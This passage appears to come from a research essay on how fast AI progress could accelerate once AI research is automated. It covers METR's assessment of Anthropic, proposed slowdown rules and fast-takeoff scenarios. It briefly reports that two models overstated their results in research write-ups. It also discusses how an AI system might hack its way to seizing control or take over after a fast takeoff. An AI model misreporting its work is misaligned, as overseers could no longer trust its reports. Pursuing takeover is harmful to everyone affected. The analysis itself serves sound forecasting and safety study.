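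The other reason is that many calculations can't begin until earlier ones have finished, and a training run consists largely of such steps. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but Trammell argues that only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. The laboratory also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were either 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion versions to test.

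*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies a similar argument to ideas. It treats insight as serial, so adding AI agents can speed up routine engineering but not the development of new architectures or theories. But an AI system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could fit a year of insights into a few days. Davidson and Houlden give an example with 30 fast AI systems for each human researcher. If only one system could usefully work on a problem, the laboratory would lose the benefit of the other 29, but its thinking would still be 30 times as fast as before.

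Better AI therefore seems able to greatly reduce delays from coordination, while delays from the serial steps inside experiments should last longer. Nobody knows how much either one slows research. Trammell thinks automation will probably produce an explosion, and says researchers have barely studied his ceiling. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

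### Data and slow feedback

A model would need to learn some things that aren't available inside a data centre. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that surpass them.

In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by learning from their own attempts. AI research has a similar advantage, because an AI system can change a training method, run it and see whether performance improves. In biology, by contrast, a system may have to wait for slow, expensive experiments with unclear results.

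Feedback could take far longer to arrive for some tasks than for others. A system learning to program might test thousands of attempts in an hour, while one learning to run a company might wait months to find out whether a decision was right, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten the wait. It could practise in a simulated economy, but someone would have to build the simulation from real data, and the system would learn any mistakes in it.

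Ord also argues that, even with unlimited compute, present methods might not produce a system that excels at work with no clear way to score the results. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) likewise rejects the common inference that superintelligence in every field would arrive shortly after AI research is automated. If they are right, slow feedback could hold back broad capabilities even while narrow ones accelerated.

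The need for real-world experience would delay some abilities useful for takeover more than others. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But an AI system could use hacking to seize control, and it can practise hacking quickly on computers. Persuading people or running organisations over long periods should be harder to learn without real experience.

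Better AI might need fewer examples to learn the same thing, so a shortage of text probably isn't a lasting obstacle. Delays in real-world experiments are harder to overcome. An excellent experimenter could learn more from each trial, but if a result takes six months to appear, the next experiment that depends on it can't start until then.

### Slowing down on purpose

People can also choose to slow down an automated laboratory. Gan studies several rules that would do so, most of them proposed by the AI Futures Project. One would require a laboratory to do its research with models at least nine months old. AI could still do all the research, but each improvement would take nine months longer to feed back into it. Another would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% to make AI more capable. Gan assumes that research speed rises with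 the square root of compute, so cutting capabilities research from 50% of compute to 5% would initially make it about 3.2 times slower.

A third proposal limits danger directly, with a ceiling on the risk that AI escapes human control in any month. In Gan's model, the danger comes both from using the current model and from moving to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both. The ceiling then works like this:

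1. The laboratory develops AI at full speed while the monthly danger is below the ceiling.
2. When the danger reaches the ceiling, it slows capability research just enough to stay there.
3. It moves the freed compute to safety research.
4. As safety improves, the laboratory can speed up again without exceeding the ceiling.

The pace of capability research now depends on progress in safety research. By the end of Gan's takeoff, AI can do research ten times as fast as at the start with the same compute, but the laboratory can use that ability only up to the ceiling.

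At full speed, takeoff in Gan's example lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Capabilities cover the upper half of their range in the last three months, when most of the danger occurs. The ceiling, at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, starts to matter after about 13 months. A rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so Gan also requires that no milestone arrive more than 12 months late, which limits takeoff to 30 months.

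A laboratory can respect both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is productive enough. In the example, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety work, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, this minimum time would exceed 30 months, and no schedule could satisfy both limits.

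Under one policy that can satisfy both, the laboratory works only on safety for the first year and then follows the original 18-month path. Compute quadruples during that year, so the laboratory can follow the path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety. Even if safety research were only about 69% as productive as Gan assumes, this would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 8%. People get an extra year to prepare, but the upper half of the capability range, the most dangerous part of takeoff, still takes only three months.

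These figures illustrate how such rules work and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. The model assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that its compute keeps growing during the delay. In practice, outside assessors would have to estimate a monthly risk that nobody can measure directly.

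Deliberate limits could slow an automated laboratory more than any other factor, because a government could in principle stop capability research altogether. They could also disappear the fastest, if a company broke the rules or a government feared losing its lead. Better AI could justify relaxing the limits by speeding up safety research. It could also increase the pressure to abandon them, because the laboratory would give up more progress with each month of delay.

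### Lambert's case for steady progress

Some sceptics think ordinary difficulties will prevent an explosion even if no one imposes a limit. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to building its successors. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because each round of self-improvement loses something. In support, he quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

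Lambert's main objection is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An AI agent can run experiments until a single score improves, but a useful model has to do well on many measures at once, including some that nobody can state precisely. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later phases of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which is a different skill from optimising one of them.

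Lambert's later essay on recursive self-improvement, *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), adds that extra AI agents bring diminishing returns and that AI can do little about scarce resources and company politics. He believes that designing and testing experiments could soon be ten times as fast, but that forming hypotheses and building intuition won't be. If experiments take up 80% of researchers' time, speeding them up tenfold makes research as a whole only 3.6 times as fast.

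Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. This is evidence against the claim that AI is good only at narrow optimisation, and such predictions are part of the judgement Lambert expects to remain scarce. The evidence is limited, since they also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete.

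Lambert also expects human understanding to become the main bottleneck. This seems right for a laboratory where people have to understand each result before approving the next step. A laboratory could remove the bottleneck by letting AI systems form and judge hypotheses themselves, but it would give up much of its control over the research. The limit on resources that he describes is harder to remove, because better ideas can't quickly produce new chips or the money to buy them. He doubts that the leading companies can keep devoting a constant share of their growing compute to research once investors examine their finances more closely.

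The prediction of linear progress is harder to assess, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Steady growth on a capability index could therefore bring very large changes in what AI can do.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips, but that this won't make the models themselves dramatically different. A fundamental breakthrough would make him reconsider. His position is consistent with highly automated engineering and continued rapid progress, but no runaway acceleration.

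### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop in which AI improves itself would have to be five to ten times stronger to be self-sustaining. He argues that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, that progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration, and that keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubts that huge numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

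On a scale where a loop of strength 1 sustains itself, Naam's estimate puts today's loop between 0.1 and 0.2. By the formula for weaker loops, AI progress would be only about 11% to 25% faster than without the loop. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a strength of about 0.6, but those figures rely on a productivity gain that is probably too high. With the smaller gains in METR's survey, the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times stronger to reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, which is close to Naam's range. His estimate therefore seems reasonable for recent AI systems, though towards the pessimistic end.

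Measurements of the current loop are much weaker evidence about a fully automated laboratory. The last few per cent of automation can matter most, so a loop that is weak today could still become strong later. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. If a later model acquired those abilities, measurements of the current loop might quickly become irrelevant.

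That possibility doesn't refute Naam, because nobody has shown that such a model is close. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that the debate needs better data. Much of that data exists only inside the companies that are automating their research.

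## Automation and the pace of progress at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to some of its internal data, which METR examined for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. Claude was by then writing over 90% of the company's code. This is the best-measured case so far of both automation and the pace of progress rising at one laboratory, and automation rose far more.

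### The share of work that Claude does

The figures for code come from Anthropic's own records. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that the share was over 90% by September, and that each engineer had contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The news site Infobae covered the filing in October.

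A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, and acknowledged that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. This figure and the later one use different baselines and may count code differently. If they are roughly comparable, though, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold between spring and late summer, and no estimate of the company's research pace shows a similar increase.

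Claude's share of research and development work is smaller but has grown even faster. Anthropic estimates, using the grading by Claude models described earlier, that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from 1% or less in February. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Benjamin Todd extended the trend and found that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the work will be as easy to automate as the first 26%, which seems optimistic if laboratories automate the easiest work first.

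A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI changes what work a company chooses to do, so the fraction of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much more the company achieves. This objection applies to these shares as much as to lines of code.

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a new and more capable model, raised their output about fourfold, gentic.news reports. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI assistance and technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

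By November, staff were informally putting the gain at about twelvefold, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. METR reviewed an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the models of the time posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but didn't think Anthropic's evidence showed this. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

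Estimates of how much AI helps can depend as much on the wording of the question as on who answers it. In the survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap may arise because people spend some of the saved time on minor improvements, such as a slightly better chart. Respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027. This increase is steady but much slower than the growth in code.

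### METR's measurement of the pace

METR used Anthropic's internal data to study progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

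The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the 1.4 estimate harder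 to trust.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that the company made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace, which one could defend using only the released models. Anthropic's own estimates had already risen as it released new models, from at least 1.5 in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later one.

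A jump could still explain part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. If dprkay is right, the lasting acceleration to use in forecasts is smaller than 1.9 times.

Based on more than the index, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear description that a computer can grade. It wouldn't be surprised by a factor close to 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR's team did not fully agree. The finding still surprised some specialists. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

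### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. That removes the most obvious alternative to better research.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. We can use this to roughly estimate the research speed-up, which is how much faster the laboratory progresses than it would without AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of that is 0.72. Other causes alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.18 times the old rate. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a speed-up of about 1.6. The full speed-up would be somewhat larger, because AI was already helping researchers somewhat during the baseline period.

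METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. On a discussion site, the user andsoitis posted an excerpt from what appears to be an April 2026 Anthropic statement. The excerpt attributes an earlier acceleration to particular advances by human researchers, "made without meaningful assistance from the models then available".

Anthropic's progress sped up in about October 2025, before Claude led much of the research. Even in February 2026, Claude led no more than 1% of research work. People may therefore have started the acceleration, with AI later helping to sustain it. AI could also have contributed from the beginning as an assistant, because the 1% excludes work that a person leads with Claude's help.

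### What Anthropic redacted

The public can't check the most important parts of this account. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help competitors speed up their own work. The removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR also says that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

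The redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that a shortage of experimental compute wasn't already holding Anthropic back severely. But a bottleneck that appears only with a thousand times as much research labour wouldn't yet be visible, and outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR could look for one.

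Anthropic's earlier public statements show how much can depend on what a company discloses. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the research speed-up below two, but that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and concluded that the public report understated what was happening.

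1.97 is below two, but a reader could easily take the public statement to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why writing 90% of the code doesn't bring a tenfold pace

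Claude's 90% of the code, its 26% of research work and the doubled pace are compatible because they count different things.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Over 90% in September 2026 | Code that Claude writes, whether or not it is important |
| Code per engineer | Over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter | Volume, including code that nobody would have written by hand |
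| Share of research work | 26% in August | Tasks that Claude leads and people supervise |
| Staff estimates | About 12 times in autumn | Employees' impressions of their own output |
| Benchmark progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate in the year to October | Growth in measured capabilities, whatever the cause |

More code helps only with the part of research that needs code. For illustration, if code has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives twice the output (8^(1/3) = 2), and 45 times the code gives about 3.6 times the output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as useful as before, eight times the code still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. His assumption that each line is as useful as before is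 doubtful, because Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates productivity.

The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict when AI speeds up writing code more than checking it.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, calculates in the opposite direction. She starts with the doubled pace and asks how much research labour it would take to produce it:

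1. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
2. Better software depends on both research labour and experimental compute. If they matter equally, and extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute, the pace rises with the square root of labour. The laboratory then needs between 4 and 9 times as much labour.
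3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the higher pace. Cotra guesses that the gain in labour now has to be about tenfold.

A tenfold gain here means researchers get ten days' worth of work done each day. Anthropic probably couldn't have matched this by hiring, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much as one person.

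Cotra notes that her result is close to the staff's estimate of twelvefold. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the staff's estimates are informal and her own could be much higher or lower. Her estimate also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute. With the slightly tighter bottleneck that Forethought considers possible (*ρ* = −0.2), the range in the second step becomes roughly 4.5 to 12. With *ρ* = −1, no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace of software progress. If AI labour has made software improve 2.5 times as fast, the bottleneck at Anthropic can't be that severe.

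Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will compound, in which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The staff's estimates are a rough check on this. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the ECI made research about 15% more productive. Between March and early November, the staff's estimates tripled, from 4 to 12. On METR's trend, the AECI was rising by about 29 points a year, or about 17 points in seven months. Tripling over 17 points is a gain of about 7% per point, roughly half the 15% threshold.

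This comparison combines a formal poll with informal reports, and the threshold is uncertain. But employees probably overestimate their gains, and even their estimates don't suggest that the loop was self-sustaining in 2026.

### The research that Claude can't yet do alone

According to METR, AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

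AI does well when a computer can score each attempt. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as violating people's privacy. Taking one at a time, it searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models to see what worked. It improved the benchmark scores for all ten without making the models less capable. Claude did this research without a person guiding each step, but benchmarks for each problem already existed, so it didn't have to decide what counted as success.

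Inventing a method is harder, even with a score to aim for. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they hadn't seen. The experiments cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

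In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on more open-ended tasks by giving them two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. Still, measured by hours of work, these projects would have counted as almost entirely automated, even though neither produced a result the original authors would accept.

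Benchmarks can also overstate progress in ordinary programming. In March 2026, researchers at METR examined code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. A laboratory whose models improve twice as fast on such tests may therefore see a smaller gain in the work it needs done.

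Claude is also getting better at judging what to do next. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude did at least as well 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, when the model was Mythos Preview. The researchers' choices at these moments may have been worse than usual, which would inflate Claude's scores. Choosing a step within a project is also easier than choosing which project to start. But research consists largely of choosing next steps, and a gain of 13 percentage points in five months suggests human judgement may not remain a bottleneck for long.

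Researchers may find it increasingly hard to tell when that changes. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

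### One company, one year

Comparable evidence from other companies is scarce. OpenAI reported a hundredfold increase in the share of its research compute that goes to AI coding, which shows that it uses AI much more than before, but not how much faster its models improve. According to a post on Redwood Research's blog, Anthropic was getting a larger speed-up than OpenAI because its best internal models were more helpful to engineers. One reader disagreed, arguing that OpenAI's models are better at difficult engineering and mathematics and therefore more useful for research. Testing either view properly would require data like METR's from both companies.

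Some evidence doesn't depend on the companies' cooperation. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Anyone can repeat the analysis using these records. However, the records mostly cover problems whose answers are easy to check, and faster discovery in mathematics wouldn't mean that a laboratory was training better models any sooner.

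Anthropic's year shows that a laboratory can automate nearly all its coding and let AI lead a quarter of its research work while its measured pace only roughly doubles. The speed of progress is therefore not simply proportional to the automated share. People still led most of the research, and progress was fast by any historical standard, so this isn't an example of high automation with slow takeoff. It also isn't clear evidence that automation caused the increase, because the public has to trust METR's account of the cause.

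A single year is also too short to show whether the rate of progress is still rising. METR's main estimate compares two average rates, and a constant rate of 29 points a year would fit it about as well as a rate that was still climbing. The difference should become clearer in 2027. If Claude comes to lead half or more of Anthropic's research and the index still rises by about 29 points a year, the extra automation will be doing little more than offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the index starts to rise by 40 or 60 points a year without a matching increase in compute, the evidence for a strong feedback loop will be much stronger than it is today.

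## Fast takeoff from a new method found by humans

Anthropic's progress began to speed up when Claude still led almost none of its research, so people can probably raise the pace on their own. If they made a much bigger discovery, a fast takeoff might follow even though AI had done little of the research behind it. The scenario usually goes like this:

1. A small team works on a way of building AI that differs from the one behind today's leading models. People do nearly all the work.
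2. For years the results are unimpressive, and few outsiders pay attention.
3. The team finds a missing piece, and its method now needs far less compute than existing ones to reach a given level of capability.
4. Enough computers for a much more capable system already exist, so the team doesn't have to wait for new chips.
5. Within weeks or months, the team trains a system well past human level, before rivals or governments have reacted. If the system has goals that humans would reject, it may be able to take over.

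### From Yudkowsky to Byrnes

Yudkowsky defended a version of this scenario in 2008, in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thought intelligence might depend on a few deep insights, so a project that found them could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to improve through many small contributions from different firms, which would copy and buy one another's work, so no single project would get far ahead.

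In Yudkowsky's scenario, people make the first discovery and the AI then redesigns itself. Because the scenario relies heavily on this self-improvement, it isn't a clear case of low automation. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critical essay, describes the predicted result as an AI going from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might work like the brain, doesn't need this second step. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a sharp takeoff even if AI does none of the research. He explains the difference with a rough formula from Bostrom:

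rate of improvement = research effort / difficulty of improving the system

People who expect automated research to cause a fast takeoff think effort will rise faster than difficulty. If effort rises a hundredfold and difficulty tenfold, improvement becomes ten times as fast. Byrnes instead expects a new method to reduce the difficulty. If it falls to a tenth, the same few people can make improvements ten times as fast.

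Byrnes's main evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. He thinks its outer layer, the cortex, uses roughly the same learning algorithm throughout, and the design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. With this one design, people have invented farming, computers and spacecraft. Neuroscientists haven't worked out the cortex's algorithm, so at least one powerful learning algorithm is left to discover. Byrnes doesn't think language models have an equivalent. He predicts, for example, that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

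He also thinks the new method will need very little compute. He guesses that people could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since then, so the largest training runs of 2026 would have used at least 250,000 times as much as the new method needs. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system.

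Byrnes also expects the last stretch of research to be short. Once the method does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, he thinks superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, where closing the same gap takes millions of person-years. He expects superintelligence within two years of that first sign, and thinks a single training run might be enough to get there.

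Language models were useful for years before they could do expert work. Byrnes argues that they became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes very little. Until a brain-like method was nearly finished, language models would outperform it at everything, so it would attract little money or attention.

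The brain shows that a general learning algorithm can run on modest resources, but not that people would finish building one soon after the first signs of success. The transformer takes only a few pages to describe, but laboratories have spent nearly a decade improving models based on it. Byrnes presents his figures as guesses, and the estimate of 30 person-years has the least support.

### What a hundredfold gain is worth

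Suppose a team finds a method that reaches any given capability with a hundredth of the usual training compute. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, the team has gained log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2, years of progress. If efficiency normally rises tenfold each year, the gain is two years.

Other estimates of the normal rate cover an even wider range. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that many published figures include gains from better data or count hardware improvements twice. He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an expected rate of about twentyfold a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what earlier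 models could do.

| Normal yearly gain in efficiency | Years of progress in a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 17.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 2 |
| 20 times | 1.5 |

These years count only software progress. Growth in training compute also raises capabilities, so the same gain represents less time on a capability index such as the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, or about 30 points. That is two years of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year, and nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A three-month training run would therefore produce two years of progress.

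A hundredfold gain in effective compute would be a very large jump, but probably not a complete takeoff. Davidson guesses that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. A hundredfold gain is half of that on a logarithmic scale, because 10,000 is 100 × 100. It could complete the takeoff only if AI was already halfway through it, and by then AI would probably be doing a good deal of research. A takeoff that starts with little automation needs a gain closer to 10,000-fold, equal to 8.4 years of software progress at threefold a year.

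### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for sudden jumps in other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends and measures each jump as Grace does, in years of progress at the earlier rate.

Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends where they suspected jumps, so the share for technology in general should be lower. Even in this sample, the chance of such a jump in a given trend was only about one in a thousand per year.

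Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. This shows that a newly discovered physical process can produce a jump far above the previous trend. But the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so it was far beyond the means of a small team.

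High-temperature superconductors come closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new class of ceramic superconductors, and a year later one worked at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before the discovery. Grace noticed the same pattern elsewhere. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

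The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how a technology can improve for years and still cause a jump. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but they couldn't fly far enough to compete with ships on that route. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. An obscure AI method might likewise improve steadily while language models remain better at every useful task, then overtake them at many tasks within a short time.

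AI progress looks smoother in the survey. AlexNet, a neural network that famously advanced image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and chess programs made no jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. But AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years. At threefold a year, the hundredfold gain in the example above is worth about four years, so the group would not have counted it. In a field that moves this quickly, a jump too small for the survey to count could still be very dangerous.

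### The transformer

The transformer is a good test of the scenario because people invented it in 2017 with practically no help from AI. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolate to larger models and estimate an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and about 350-fold at 2023 levels.

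The estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, whose biggest model had 29 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. If the estimates are roughly right, though, the transformer brought a roughly hundredfold gain in 2017, and no takeoff followed. AI was still far below human level, and laboratories didn't yet have enough compute to get the most out of the transformer.

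In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. If researchers invented an equally important method in 2030, a leading laboratory could apply enormous compute to it almost at once. A method like the transformer could then deliver its full 350-fold gain in one training run instead of gradually over six years.

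However, this version of the scenario requires a large laboratory. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new method might do worse than existing ones at small scale, so a laboratory would need some reason to risk an expensive run on it. Alexander also doubts that a new method would necessarily speed up progress. Laboratories might turn to alternatives only when language models stopped improving, and progress could then continue at the old rate.

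Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they could measure up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. So much progress from one idea fits Yudkowsky's view of AI better than Hanson's. It also makes the "normal" yearly rate in the worked example hard to define. Even if nobody invents anything, the efficiency of ever larger modern models appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

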